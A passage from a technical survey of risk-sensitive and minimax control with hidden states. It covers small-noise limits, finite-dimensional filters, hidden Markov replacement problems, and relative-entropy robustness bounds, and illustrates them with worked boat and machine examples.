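The problem can be treated more directly when the sensor leaves only a few candidate states. Kjellqvist (2023), in *Minimax dual control with finite-dimensional information state*, shows that a bounded number of candidates makes the information state finite-dimensional. His main example is close to the boat with the sounder: a state that adds up its inputs, measured only in magnitude. He derives a simple suboptimal controller that guarantees a bound on the effect of disturbances relative to their size. Its correction is proportional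 to the measured distance, with a gain computed beforehand. The controller learns, forgets and relearns the sign. It has to forget because near the centreline a small disturbance can carry the boat across without changing the reading in a way that reveals the crossing.

As an alternative, Baras and Patel propose a controller that chooses the $u$ that minimises the worst case of $G$ directly, without first estimating the state, and uses some function $U$ in place of the future stress. If $\max_x\{p(x)+U(x)\}$ is at least as large as the minimised worst case at every step, it is a guaranteed bound on the cost. For the boat with one correction left, $U(x) = \tfrac12x^2$, the cost of doing nothing, meets this condition and gives $u = 0$ in the tie. The controller is not guaranteed to be optimal, but the bound can be checked without computing $W$.

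### Continuous time

James and colleagues had taken the same limit for continuous time in 1993, by what they called a formal analysis. They regarded the information state for the game as the main contribution of that paper. The forward half of the calculation is short. With noise of variance $\varepsilon$ per unit of time in both the state and the readings, and a scalar state, substitute $\sigma = e^{\mu p/\varepsilon}$ into the modified Zakai equation. The result is

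$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial t} = -f\,\frac{\partial p}{\partial x} + \frac\mu2\left(\frac{\partial p}{\partial x}\right)^2 + L + \frac1\mu\left(h\,\dot y - \tfrac12h^2\right) + \varepsilon\left(\frac12\frac{\partial^2p}{\partial x^2} - \frac1\mu\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right).$$

Dropping the last bracket gives the continuous-time version of Whittle's past stress.

The step is formal for two reasons. The readings have no derivative $\dot y$, though a transformation like the one that removes the $dy$ term from the Zakai equation deals with this. The second derivative of $p$ may also be large. Where two different histories lead to the same state with equal stress, $p$ has a kink, and the dropped term is large there however small $\varepsilon$ is.

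The backward half still involves a differential equation on a space of functions, the same obstacle as before the limit. Albertini and Dai Pra, in *Small parameter limit for discrete-time partially observed risk-sensitive control problems*, judged that the mathematics of their day did not allow a complete proof. They report one rigorous result that avoids the equation, that the cost converges for each fixed control in a suitable class. This alone does not imply that the minimum cost over all controls converges, since the speed of convergence may differ from one control to the next.

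Baras and colleagues also identified the limit as a differential game in which the controller sees only the output. In *Output feedback risk-sensitive control and dynamic games*, Charalambous (1997) related the two problems by the same kind of logarithmic transformation. The continuous-time theory is much more complete when the state is fully observed. The value function then depends only on the state and time, and mathematicians have proved that it converges to the value of the corresponding game.

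### Noise that is not Gaussian

The noise has been Gaussian so far, but the limit requires a much weaker assumption. Albertini and Dai Pra assume only a large deviation principle, meaning that the probability of a disturbance near $w$ behaves like $e^{-I(w)/\varepsilon}$ for some rate function $I$. Gaussian noise has $I(w) = w^2/2$. A density proportional to $e^{-I(w)/\varepsilon}$ satisfies this principle if $I$ is continuous, grows without bound and makes $e^{-I}$ integrable.

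The limit is the same game with $I$ replacing the quadratic penalty on nature's disturbances, and the law of the noise determines the form of the worst case. Under the quadratic penalty, nature spreads a two-metre displacement evenly over four steps. Under $I(w) = \sqrt{|w|}$, four pushes of half a metre have a total penalty of 2.83 and one push of two metres has a penalty of 1.41, so the controller has to prepare for a single shock.

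The assumption restricts how the tails shrink with $\varepsilon$. If noise with exponential tails is rescaled to variance $\varepsilon$, the probability of a one-metre push falls like $e^{-c/\sqrt\varepsilon}$ for some constant $c$, much more slowly than $e^{-1/\varepsilon}$. The penalty for every push is then zero in the limit, and the theorem does not apply. Bounded noise rescaled in the same way has an infinite penalty for every nonzero push, so for process noise the limit is control without disturbances. Measurement noise must have a finite penalty at every value, which rules out a sensor with bounded error.

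Albertini and Dai Pra set $\mu = 1$, so their risk parameter is $1/\varepsilon$. Their dynamics can be any continuous function of state, control and noise, without the bounds that James and colleagues impose, and the sensor can also be unbounded. The running and final costs must still be bounded and continuous.

This generality required a change in the proof, because without growth conditions on the model, the value is unbounded as a function of the information state and the large deviation estimates fail. Albertini and Dai Pra therefore treat the value as a function of the whole record of readings and controls. They also divide the information state by the likelihood of the readings, which bounds its logarithm by the sum of the largest possible step costs. The new technical step is to prove that the operations of a filter preserve the large deviation property. The delicate operation is conditioning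 on a reading, because it divides by an exponentially small probability.

The same framework covers finite-state systems in which the probability of a transition is proportional to $e^{-I/\varepsilon}$, where $I$ depends on the two states and the control. Baras and James used the same limit to connect their game for such systems to a risk-sensitive problem.

Albertini, Dai Pra and Prior, in *Small parameter limit for ergodic, discrete-time, partially observed, risk-sensitive control problems*, extended the result to an infinite horizon, where the criterion is the average cost per step. For each $\varepsilon$, the smallest achievable cost per step is $\lambda^\varepsilon$. They prove that every limit point of $\lambda^\varepsilon$ as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero appears in a solution of the game's dynamic programming equation. They also show that every bounded solution of that equation contains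 the value of the game.

The result requires an assumption that they call the most restrictive one. Roughly, changing the present state and control must never change the probability of any next state by more than a bounded amount on the exponential scale. Their example satisfies this because its state space is compact. The linear boat violates it because its offset is unbounded and the currents are Gaussian, so the probability of reaching a distant point depends too strongly on where the boat is now.

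### How good is the approximation?

None of these theorems establishes how small the noise has to be. James and colleagues remark that, if certainty equivalence holds for the game, Whittle's controller is approximately optimal for small $\varepsilon$, but they give no error bound. Their remark also doesn't follow from the theorem alone, which shows only that the best achievable values converge. For a given policy to be near-optimal, its own cost must converge as well. That is plausible when the policy depends smoothly on the data, but less clear where the estimate jumps from one state to another.

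*Implementation of a Dynamic Game Controller for Partially Observed Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems* (Teolis, James and Baras, 1993), a two-page conference paper, describes an implementation of the certainty-equivalent controller for the game. Nobody seems to have published an error bound for Whittle's approximate controller, or a numerical comparison of that controller with the exact risk-sensitive optimum of a nonlinear problem with a hidden state.

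A problem small enough to solve by hand gives some idea of the size of the error. The boat is known to be one metre off the centreline, but the helmsman does not know how strongly it responds to the rudder. A correction $u$ moves it by $xu$ metres, where $x$ is Gaussian with mean 1 and variance $\varepsilon$. One correction remains, and the cost is $\tfrac12(1-xu)^2 + \tfrac12u^2$. The product of a hidden quantity and the control makes the problem nonlinear. For a given $u$ the cost is still quadratic in $x$, so with risk parameter $\mu/\varepsilon$ a Gaussian integral gives the exact criterion:

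$$\frac{(1-u)^2}{2(1-\mu u^2)} + \tfrac12u^2 - \frac{\varepsilon}{2\mu}\log(1-\mu u^2).$$

The small-noise limit drops the last term. At $\mu = 0.5$ the saddle condition holds. The minimum stress estimate is $x = 0.858$, and the recipe gives $u = 0.494$, which is also the optimal control in the game. So certainty equivalence causes no loss, and any error comes from the noise not being small. The table compares the recipe with the controller that minimises the average cost, $u = 1/(2+\varepsilon)$. The last two columns show how far the exponential criterion is above its minimum under each controller.

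| $\varepsilon$ | Best correction | Excess, Whittle's recipe | Excess, average-cost controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.313 | 14.6% | 0.19% |
| 0.1 | 0.465 | 0.30% | 0.05% |
| 0.01 | 0.491 | 0.003% | 0.014% |

The recipe's loss falls roughly as the square of $\varepsilon$. But the recipe beats the average-cost controller, which ignores risk, only when $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.02, which means knowing the boat's response to within about 15%. Above that, the recipe does worse because it drops a term that is close to $\tfrac12\varepsilon u^2$ for small $u$. This term is the amount that uncertainty about the effect of a correction $u$ adds to the average cost, and the average-cost controller takes it into account.

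## Cases in which the optimal controller can be computed

A computer can always run Whittle's recipe, but the recipe is reliable only when the noise is small. Computing the exact controller requires a finite list of numbers that describes the information state and a solvable dynamic programming equation over those numbers. Moore and Baras (1995), in *Finite-Dimensional Optimal Controllers for Nonlinear Plants*, describe the goal as finite-dimensional controllers obtained from finite-dimensional calculations. Whittle's linear problem meets both requirements. A few nonlinear systems, and every system with finitely many states, meet the first requirement exactly, but meeting the second takes an amount of computation that grows quickly with the size of the system.

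### Nonlinear systems that are linear underneath

Take a scalar state with $dx = f(x)\,dt + dw$ and readings $dy = x\,dt + dv$, where the noises have unit variance, and leave steering aside for the moment. Let $\varphi$ be a function with derivative $f$, and write the information state as $\sigma_t(x) = e^{\varphi(x)} q_t(x)$. Substituting this into the modified Zakai equation removes the terms in which $f$ multiplies a derivative of $q$, and leaves

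$$dq = \left[\tfrac12 q'' - \tfrac12\left(f' + f^2\right) q + \mu L\, q\right]dt + x\,q\,dy.$$

The cost $L$ is quadratic in $x$ and the sensor is linear. If $f' + f^2$ is also a polynomial of degree at most two, the equation for $q$ is that of a linear problem, and $q$ stays Gaussian if it starts Gaussian. The information state is then a known function, $e^{\varphi}$, times a Gaussian, so a mean, a variance and a scale factor describe it completely.

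Beneš found this condition for ordinary filtering in 1981. Bensoussan and Elliott (1996), in *General finite-dimensional risk-sensitive problems and small noise limits*, obtained the risk-sensitive counterparts of the Kalman and Beneš filters. In 1995, Baras and colleagues reported that the risk-sensitive equation has an explicit solution wherever the classical one does. For a quadratic cost, this is because $\mu L$ only adds a quadratic term to the equation above, which already contains one.

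Few drifts meet the condition that $f' + f^2$ be at most quadratic in $x$. The drift $f(x) = \tanh x$, which pushes a boat away from the centreline at a speed of at most 1, meets it because $f' + f^2$ equals 1 everywhere. The reverse push, $f(x) = -\tanh x$, does not, because $f' + f^2 = 1 - 2/\cosh^2 x$. A cubic restoring force also fails the condition. In several dimensions, the nonlinear part of the drift must also derive from a potential that solves a partial differential equation with a quadratic right-hand side. Charalambous, Dey and Elliott (1998), in *New Finite-Dimensional Risk-Sensitive Filters*, extended the class to sensors that also measure the increments of the state, and gave two explicit families of drifts, one using ratios of polynomials and the other ratios of exponentials such as $\tanh$. They still describe explicit solutions outside the linear case as rare.

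The nonlinear filter in the $\tanh$ example is equivalent to a pair of linear filters. Suppose a current carries the boat at one metre per unit of time, plus random jostling, and the helmsman does not know whether it flows left or right. If both directions are equally likely, the boat's displacement due to the water has the same probability law as the solution of $dx = \tanh(x)\,dt + dw$ started from zero. The factor $e^{\varphi} = \cosh x$ is the average of $e^x$ and $e^{-x}$, so the information state is a sum of two Gaussians, one for each direction. If $q$ has mean $r$ and variance $P$, the Gaussians have means $r + P$ and $r - P$, and the weight of the first is $e^{2r}$ times that of the second.

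The control adds another restriction. If it acts directly on $x$, the equation gains a term $-u f(x)\,q$, which is quadratic only if $f$ is linear. The control therefore has to act on parts of the state that do not enter $\varphi$. In the example, let $x$ be the displacement caused by the water and $z$ the sum of the helmsman's corrections, so that the offset is $x + z$. The method works because the control moves only $z$, which the helmsman knows.

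With no cost on the final state, integrating the information state at the end gives a factor $\cosh r$, which amounts to a final cost of $\tfrac1\mu\log\cosh r$ on the filter's mean. This cost is not quadratic, so the backward half of the calculation is still not a matrix recursion and the optimal control is not linear. But the designer now has a dynamic programming problem in only two numbers, $r$ and $z$. A grid of 100 values for each has 10,000 entries per time step, which is a small computation compared with a table over all densities.

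One can also choose the cost to make the equation solvable. Charalambous and colleagues add the running cost $(f^2 + f')/2\mu$, which cancels the troublesome term for any drift. If $f$ is increasing, the added cost is never negative, so the new criterion is an upper bound on the original one. The bound is loose when $\mu$ is small, because the added cost is proportional to $1/\mu$. Some other explicit solutions apply more narrowly. *Solvable risk-sensitive control problems with output feedback* (1994) covers linear dynamics with a sensor that reads a quadratic function of the state, but only for a constant control.

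### A test for the size of the controller

Charalambous (1998), in *Finite-Dimensionality of Information States in Optimal Control of Stochastic Systems*, gave a test for whether a suitable substitution exists, which a designer can apply to the model before trying to solve the problem. The test uses the operators that act on the information state. One operator, $\mathcal A$, describes how the density changes between readings and includes the cost, and another multiplies the density by $h(x)$ when a reading arrives. The commutator of two operators, $\mathcal A\mathcal B - \mathcal B\mathcal A$, is the difference between applying them in one order and in the other. The designer takes commutators of the operators, then commutators of the results, and counts the linearly independent operators. Charalambous calls the collection the sufficient statistic algebra.

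For a scalar linear system with quadratic cost, taking commutators produces a list of only four operators: $\mathcal A$, multiplication by $x$, differentiation, and multiplication by a constant. The risk parameter changes a coefficient in $\mathcal A$ but not the number of operators, which is why Whittle's filter is no larger than Kalman's. If the sensor measures $x^3$, the list is infinite, because it includes multiplication by $x^3$, $x^4$, $x^5$, and so on.

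*Lie algebraic methods in optimal control of stochastic systems with exponential-of-integral cost* (1999) explains that when the list is finite, its length limits the order of the controller, meaning the number of quantities the controller must update. The information state is then a product of exponentials of the listed operators, each with one time-varying coefficient, and the Wei–Norman method gives ordinary differential equations for the coefficients. The test concerns only the filter, and even when the filter is small, the remaining control problem can be nonlinear and require a numerical solution, as the $\tanh$ example shows.

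### Systems with finitely many states

If the hidden state takes only $n$ values, the information state is a list of $n$ numbers, whatever the dynamics and the cost. Baras and James developed the theory for this case, and *Risk-Sensitive Optimal Control of Hidden Markov Models* (Fernandez-Gaucherand and Marcus, 1994) studies the structure of the optimal controllers.

In each period the system is in a state $i$ and the controller chooses $u$, which incurs a cost $c(i,u)$. The state moves to $j$ with probability $p_{ij}(u)$, and the controller receives one of $m$ possible readings, $y$, with probability $q_{jy}(u)$. Define a matrix $D(u)$ with entries $p_{ij}(u)\,e^{\mu c(i,u)}$. The update is then a matrix product,

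$$\sigma_{k+1} = T(u_k, y_{k+1})\,\sigma_k, \qquad T(u,y) = m\,\mathrm{diag}\left(q_{1y}(u),\dots,q_{ny}(u)\right) D(u)^\top,$$

where $\sigma_0$ is the initial distribution. The factor $m$ comes from the reference measure, under which all $m$ readings are equally likely. At $\mu = 0$ the recursion is Bayes's rule without the normalisation. Costs are bounded over a finite horizon, so breakdown cannot occur.

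Suppose a machine is faulty with probability 0.1, a fault costs 1 per period, and $\mu$ is chosen so that $e^\mu = 4$. The machine neither fails nor recovers, and the controller does not see the cost until the end. After one period and a reading that is equally likely in both states, the weight on "working" is still 0.9 and the weight on "faulty" is $0.1 \times 4 = 0.4$. The normalised weight on "faulty" is therefore $0.4/(0.9 + 0.4)$, or about 0.31. The probability of a fault given the reading is still 0.1, because the reading gives no information about the machine's state.

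The controller isn't mistaken about the machine. As with the boat's two possible histories, the figure of 0.31 reflects past losses as well as probability, and a further loss counts four times as heavily in the faulty history as in the other. Suppose one more period remains and the controller can pay now to avoid any fault cost in it. At the start of the machine's life, when the probability of a fault is also 0.1 but nothing has been lost, it should pay at most 0.19, and after the first period at most 0.47. A controller that minimised average cost would pay at most 0.1 in both cases.

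According to Fernandez-Gaucherand and Marcus, Shiryaev proved in the early 1960s that the conditional distribution of the state is generally not a sufficient statistic for control when costs are not additive, and a later paper on hidden Markov chains failed to account for this result.

Informative readings change the weights in the same way that they change probabilities. If a reading that is correct four times in five indicates a working machine, it divides the odds of a fault by four. This exactly cancels the cost factor, so the weight on "faulty" returns to 0.1, while the true probability falls to 0.027. If uninformative readings continue instead, the weight rises to 0.64 after two periods and 0.88 after three, while the probability stays at 0.1.

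### The shape of the solution

The dynamic programming equation for the chain is

$$S(\sigma,k) = \min_u \frac1m\sum_y S\left(T(u,y)\sigma,\,k+1\right), \qquad S(\sigma,M) = \sum_i \sigma(i).$$

As in the general theory, $S$ is concave, and the best control does not change when all the weights are multiplied by the same number. Fernandez-Gaucherand and Marcus prove that in the finite case $S$ is also piecewise linear, which the general theory does not establish. At each step it is the smallest of finitely many linear functions of $\sigma$, which a computer can store exactly without a grid.

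The number of functions may be very large, however. Each function at step $k$ comes from choosing a control and, for every possible reading, a function from step $k+1$. With two controls and two readings, the count is at most 1, 2, 8, 128, 32,768 and about 2.1 billion, counting back from the last step. Many of these functions are never the smallest and can be dropped, which also makes the average-cost problem tractable for small chains.

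Fernandez-Gaucherand and Marcus derived the optimal policy in more detail for a standard replacement problem. A unit is working or failed, and in each period the controller keeps it or replaces it. Keeping a failed unit costs $C$, keeping a working one costs nothing, and replacement costs $R > C$. A working unit fails with probability $\theta$ per period, except that a new unit always works in the period after its installation. The optimal policy replaces the unit when the ratio of the weight on "failed" to the weight on "working" reaches a threshold. Depending on $R$ and the time remaining, the threshold may be infinite, in which case the controller keeps the unit whatever the ratio. *Analysis of a risk-sensitive control problem for hidden Markov chains* (Hernández-Hernández, Marcus and Fard, 1999) also studies the structure of controllers for this problem.

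Risk aversion can raise or lower the replacement threshold. Let $C = 1$, $\theta = 0.1$ and $e^\mu = 4$, and suppose there are no past costs, so that the weights are probabilities. With $R = 1.5$ and two periods left, the risk-averse controller replaces the unit when the probability of failure exceeds 0.46, while the average-cost controller waits until it exceeds 0.74. Risk aversion lowers the threshold here because the cost of keeping a unit that may have failed is uncertain, and replacing the unit removes that uncertainty.

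Now suppose $R = 2.85$, three periods are left, and the unit has certainly failed. Keeping it costs exactly 3. Replacing it costs 2.85 plus a one-in-ten chance of losing another 1, for a total of 2.95 on average but 3.04 under the exponential criterion. The average-cost controller therefore replaces the unit and the risk-averse one keeps it. Fernandez-Gaucherand and Marcus point out this second effect and conclude that a risk-neutral controller may replace at prices where a risk-averse one would not. This is correct for the price above which a controller never replaces, but the first example shows that we can infer little from it about how readily either controller replaces a unit that may have failed at lower prices.

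In the limit as $\mu$ goes to infinity, the controller never replaces the unit if $R \ge 2C$. If $R < 2C$, it replaces the unit at every step except the last, however good the unit looks. This rule is based on the worst case, in which a new unit fails as early as the model allows, so a replacement is certain to save only the fault cost of the current period and the next.

### Other attitudes to risk

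The small information state is special to the exponential utility. Bäuerle and Rieder (2015), in *Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, minimise the certainty equivalent $U^{-1}(E[U(C)])$ for any continuous increasing function $U$. They show that the controller then needs the joint conditional distribution of the hidden state and the cost accumulated so far. Their proof adds the accumulated cost to the hidden state and applies Bayes's rule to the pair, without using a reference measure. It assumes bounded costs, compact control sets, and continuous, bounded transition densities.

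Suppose a new machine fails with probability 0.1 in each period and then stays faulty at a cost of 1 per period, and no reading arrives for three periods. After those three periods, the machine is still working with probability 0.729. The probability that it is faulty with a past cost of 2 is 0.1, with a past cost of 1 is 0.09, and with a past cost of 0 is 0.081. For a general $U$, the controller needs all four probabilities, and the list grows with every period.

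Under the exponential criterion, the past cost $s$ matters only through the probability-weighted sum of $e^{\mu s}$ in each state. With $e^\mu = 4$, the three faulty entries combine into $0.1 \times 16 + 0.09 \times 4 + 0.081 = 2.041$, compared with 0.729 for "working". Bäuerle and Rieder thus recover the information state of James and colleagues as a special case.

Their framework also simplifies when the cost does not depend on the hidden state. The controller then knows the accumulated cost, as the investors in Lleo and Runggaldier do, and needs only this cost and the ordinary conditional distribution. Replacing the exponential with a power function helps little, because the controller still needs the joint distribution.

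Laschos, Seidel and Obermayer (2019), in *Multivariate Utility Optimization*, treat finite chains over a finite horizon when $U$ is a sum of exponentials, $\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{sign}(\lambda_i)\,e^{\lambda_i C}$, with positive weights $w_i$. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so the controller can keep one information vector for each $\lambda_i$. Each exponential then behaves like a separate objective with its own running cost, and the problem becomes a fully observed one in which the controller optimizes a single function of several accumulated costs.

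For a two-state machine and two exponentials, the controller keeps four weights and the latest reading, whereas the joint distribution of state and cost, with cost divided into 100 levels, has 200 entries. This advantage disappears as the number of exponentials grows. The method also works approximately for utilities close to a sum of exponentials, because if two utility functions differ by at most $\varepsilon$ over the range of possible costs, the best policy for one is within $2\varepsilon$ of the best for the other. It does not cover every attitude to risk. The slope of a utility $U$ built from these exponentials is a sum of positive exponentials, which is convex and so cannot rise and then fall. If someone cares only about keeping the cost below a threshold, the slope of their utility does rise and then fall, and the controller needs the full joint distribution.

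The backward computation still has to be done in all these cases. For a chain with ten states, only the proportions between the weights matter, so the grid has nine dimensions, and with 20 levels in each it has about 500 billion points. The average-cost problem is just as large. Two exponentials roughly double the number of dimensions, which roughly squares the number of grid points.

### Estimating and following a signal

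The backward computation disappears when the controller's only task is to estimate the state, provided that each estimate is judged on its own. Moore, Elliott and Dey (1997), in *Risk-sensitive Generalizations of Minimum Variance Estimation and Control*, choose the estimate $\xi$ that minimises the conditional average of $\exp(\tfrac\mu2(x-\xi)^2)$, where $x$ is the present state. No past cost is involved, so the ordinary conditional density is enough. In the linear Gaussian model that density has the Kalman mean $\hat x$ and variance $\Sigma$, and the average is

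$$(1-\mu\Sigma)^{-1/2}\exp\left(\frac{\mu\,(\hat x-\xi)^2}{2(1-\mu\Sigma)}\right), \qquad \mu\Sigma < 1.$$

The minimum is at $\xi = \hat x$, so the risk-sensitive estimate is the Kalman estimate whatever the value of $\mu$. Because the Gaussian density is symmetric, weighting large errors more or less heavily does not shift the estimate in either direction.

A lopsided distribution gives a different result. If the state is 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, the estimate with the smallest mean-square error is 0.10. With $e^\mu = 4$, the risk-averse estimate is 0.15, which reduces the larger error that occurs when the state is 1.

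Moore and colleagues apply the same one-step criterion to a control problem, where the controller chooses $u$ to keep the next reading close to zero. In the linear Gaussian model, $u$ changes the mean of that reading but not its variance. If the controller can bring every component of the predicted reading to zero, doing so is optimal for every $\mu$. With fewer controls than readings, it cannot avoid some deviation, and a risk-averse controller then gives more weight to the directions in which the reading is most uncertain.

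The estimate stops being the Kalman estimate when the exponent contains all the errors made so far. Charalambous and colleagues give the result for continuous time. With $dx = Ax\,dt + dw$ and the readings and noise covariances used earlier, the best estimate obeys

$$d\hat x = A\hat x\,dt + PH^\top V^{-1}(dy - H\hat x\,dt), \qquad \dot P = AP + PA^\top + W - P\left(H^\top V^{-1}H - \mu Q\right)P,$$

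where $Q$ weights the errors. The first equation has the form of the Kalman filter. The second is Bensoussan and van Schuppen's equation for the covariance in the control problem, and for positive $\mu$ it makes $P$ larger, so the filter responds more strongly to new readings.

In the scalar example with $A = 0$ and all other coefficients equal to 1, the risk-sensitive filter has a steady gain of $1/\sqrt{1-\mu}$, compared with 1 for the Kalman filter. At $\mu = 0.5$ the gain is 1.41, which raises the mean-square error by 6% and lowers the exponential criterion per unit of time from 1.00 to 0.71. For any $\mu$ above 0.5, the Kalman filter's criterion becomes infinite on long runs, while the risk-sensitive filter keeps it finite for all $\mu < 1$.

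Tracking, where the state should follow a given path $z_k$ instead of staying at zero, is a control problem and needs both halves of the theory. Collings and colleagues solved it for linear systems. As in LQG, the optimal control adds to the feedback a term that depends on the future of the path and comes from a backward recursion. Unlike in LQG, the path also enters the filter. In the scalar case with error weight $Q$, the cost step replaces the filter mean $m_k$ by $\tilde m_k$, where

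$$\tilde m_k - z_k = \frac{m_k - z_k}{1 - \mu\Omega_k Q}.$$

For positive $\mu$, the cost step moves the filter's mean farther from the path, just as Whittle's filter moves the mean away from zero when the target is zero. In estimation with accumulated errors, the filter's own mean replaces the path, so the distance is zero and the mean does not move. The cost step still increases the variance, so only the gain differs from the Kalman filter's.

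Collings and colleagues also consider a constant target. A cost that penalises both the tracking error and the control effort leaves a permanent error, because holding the state at a nonzero target usually takes a constant nonzero control. They therefore penalise changes in the control instead of its size, which makes zero error possible in the long run if the model is exact, though the error may persist if the model is wrong. For tracking on a finite chain, they round the information state to a finite set of values and solve the dynamic programming equation approximately.

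## How far the criterion protects against a wrong model

Every controller described so far is designed as if its model were correct. Whittle's filter needs $A$, $H$ and the noise covariances, and the controller for a finite chain needs every transition probability. In practice these numbers are estimates. The dual form of the exponential criterion gives a guarantee for when they are wrong.

### A bound for every other law

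Let $P$ be the law of the noise in the design model and $\tilde P$ the true law. The dual form makes $\rho_\mu(C)$ the supremum of $\tilde E[C] - \tfrac1\mu D(\tilde P\|P)$ over all laws, and the true law is one of them. So for every $\mu > 0$,

$$\tilde E[C] \le \rho_\mu(C) + \frac1\mu D(\tilde P\|P).$$

The left side is the ordinary average cost in the real world. The first term on the right depends only on the design model, so the designer can compute it. The second measures how wrong the model is. Dupuis, James and Petersen base their robustness analysis on this inequality in *Robust Properties of Risk–Sensitive Control* (2000). Boel, James and Petersen prove a two-term bound of the same kind for estimators in *Robustness and risk-sensitive filtering*.

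The derivation doesn't assume linearity, Gaussian noise or a visible state. The policy can be any function of the readings, including one that runs a filter built on the wrong model. For a given $\mu$, the risk-sensitive controller minimises the first term, so it has the lowest guarantee.

In the earlier example, $x$ is Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 1, the cost is $x^2/2$ and $\mu = 0.5$, so the criterion is 1.69. If the true mean is $1+s$, the relative entropy is $s^2/2$, the bound is $1.69 + s^2$, and the true average cost is $1 + s + s^2/2$. At $s = 1$ the bound is 2.69 and the true cost is 2.5. At $s = -1$ the bound is still 2.69, but the true cost is only 0.5 because the error moves $x$ towards the target.

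Suppose the boat with the noisy receiver is in a current with a steady sideways drift of one metre per step that the model omits. This error has relative entropy ½ per step. The controller for $\mu = 0.2$ has a criterion of 1.98 per step, so its average cost is guaranteed to be at most $1.98 + 2.5 = 4.48$. With this drift, its actual cost is 3.00, compared with 4.12 for the LQG controller. The LQG controller has the lower cost when the model is right, and the two costs are equal at a drift of about 0.34 metres per step.

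### Errors that grow with the state

A wrong coefficient in the dynamics does more harm the further the state is from its target, so nobody can state its relative entropy before knowing how the system behaves. Dupuis and colleagues handle this by using the bound twice. In their continuous-time setting, the true drift differs from the model's by $\Delta(x)$, with $|\Delta(x)|^2 \le a|x|^2 + a_0$, and the noise has unit variance in every direction. The cost rate is $\tfrac12|x|^2$. Relative entropy then accumulates at the average rate $\tfrac12|\Delta(x)|^2$, which is itself bounded in terms of the cost. Solving the resulting inequality for the average cost gives

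$$\text{average cost per unit time} \le \frac{\lambda + a_0/\mu}{1 - a/\mu} \qquad \text{if } a < \mu,$$

where $\lambda$ is the criterion per unit time under the design model. If $\lambda$ is finite and $a < \mu$, the true system therefore cannot run away.

A scalar example shows that the bound can be sharp. Let the design model, with its controller already in place, be $dx = -x\,dt + dw$. The criterion per unit time is $\lambda = (1-\sqrt{1-\mu})/2\mu$ for $\mu \le 1$ and infinite for $\mu > 1$. Suppose the true drift is $-0.5x$, so the restoring force is half as strong as in the design model. With $\mu = 0.75$, $\lambda$ is 1/3 and the bound is 0.5, which equals the true average cost. If the restoring force is instead 1.5 times as strong as in the design model, the bound is still 0.5 but the true cost is 0.17.

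In the first case, the wrong drift is the opponent's best choice, which here is a linear system with a different coefficient. Yoon, Ugrinovskii and Petersen found in *On the worst-case disturbance of minimax optimal control* that the worst-case system in the more general problem described next is also the nominal one with changed parameters.

The argument is a stochastic version of the small gain theorem, a standard result in robust control. Dupuis and colleagues prove a general form in which two uncertain systems feed each other in a loop. Each system has a bound on the factor by which it amplifies its input, and the loop is stable if the product of the two factors is below 1.

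### Choosing μ from an entropy budget

Minimax LQG control is a design method based on this bound. The designer sets a limit $d$ on model error and looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case average cost over all noise laws with $D(\tilde P\|P) \le d$. Petersen, James and Dupuis introduced this description of uncertainty for discrete time in *Minimax optimal control of stochastic uncertain systems with relative entropy constraints* (2000). In a 1997 conference paper, they treated the problem in a general nonlinear setting and obtained the linear controller as a special case.

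Petersen (2006), in *Minimax LQG Control*, explains how the problem reduces to LEQG. For a fixed policy, the worst case is a maximisation over laws under one constraint. The average cost is linear in the law and the relative entropy is convex, so a Lagrange multiplier removes the constraint without any loss. The multiplier is $1/\mu$, which gives

$$\sup_{D(\tilde P\|P)\le d} \tilde E[C] = \min_{\mu>0}\left\{\rho_\mu(C) + \frac d\mu\right\}.$$

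The bound above holds for every $\mu$, and this equation adds that the best $\mu$ attains it. Minimising over policies as well gives two minimisations, which can be done in either order. The designer can therefore solve Whittle's problem for each $\mu$, add $d/\mu$, and then search over the single number $\mu$. Because this search compares values of the criterion, Shaiju and Petersen derived the exact optimal cost in discrete time.

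Petersen's proof requires that some probability law satisfy the constraint strictly. The condition he prints has the wrong sign, but the design model has relative entropy zero and so meets the requirement whenever $d$ is positive. He also assumes that an unconstrained opponent could make the cost infinite.

The one-step example from Whittle's theory is small enough to show the whole procedure. A hidden offset $x$ has mean 1 and variance 1 in the model, and the cost of a correction $u$ is $\tfrac12(x+u)^2 + \tfrac12u^2$. The smallest criterion is $\tfrac{1}{2(2-\mu)} - \tfrac{1}{2\mu}\log(1-\mu)$, and minimising this plus $d/\mu$ gives:

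| Budget $d$ | Best $\mu$ | Size of correction | Average cost if the model is right | Worst case within the budget | Worst case with the LQG correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.879 | 0.880 |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 1.20 | 1.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 1.95 | 2.03 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 3.90 | 4.22 |

The calculation now determines the risk parameter $\mu$. This partly answers the complaint that a designer has little basis for choosing $\mu$, since the designer instead has to decide how far the model may be from the truth. But the gain over LQG is modest here, because much of the worst case is a wider spread of $x$, which no correction can reduce.

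For small budgets $d$, the worst case exceeds the nominal cost by about $\sqrt{2d\,\mathrm{Var}(C)}$, the minimum of $\tfrac\mu2\mathrm{Var}(C) + d/\mu$ over $\mu > 0$. Even a small budget therefore has a noticeable effect. In the table, $d = 0.01$ adds 17%.

### Where the budget comes from

Relative entropy has no everyday scale, so the designer has to translate known tolerances into it. Shifting the mean by one standard deviation gives a relative entropy of 0.5, and doubling the variance gives 0.153. The relative entropies of independent errors add up over time, so a budget of 0.5 for a voyage of 100 steps covers a steady current of 0.1 metres per step. The designer can also consider how easily data would reveal the error. At 0.5 per voyage, one could barely tell the true law from the model using the noise record of a single voyage, so someone who has tested the model on few voyages has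 little reason to choose a smaller budget.

The budget also determines which model errors the criterion protects against. Petersen gives an example with cost $x^2/2$ and a budget of ½, where the model says that $x$ has mean 0 and variance 1. The nominal cost is 0.5 and the worst case is 1.573. If only the mean can shift, the worst case is 1, because the budget allows a shift of one standard deviation. The budget also allows the variance to grow to 3.15, which produces the worst case of 1.573. A designer who wants protection only against a shift in the mean therefore has to accept protection against a threefold variance too.

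A fixed budget is awkward for wrong coefficients, whose entropy depends on the state and control. Petersen therefore lets the budget grow with a signal $z_k = E_1x_k + E_2u_k$ and requires

$$D(\tilde P\|P) \le \tilde E\left[\tfrac12\sum_k |z_k|^2 + d\right].$$

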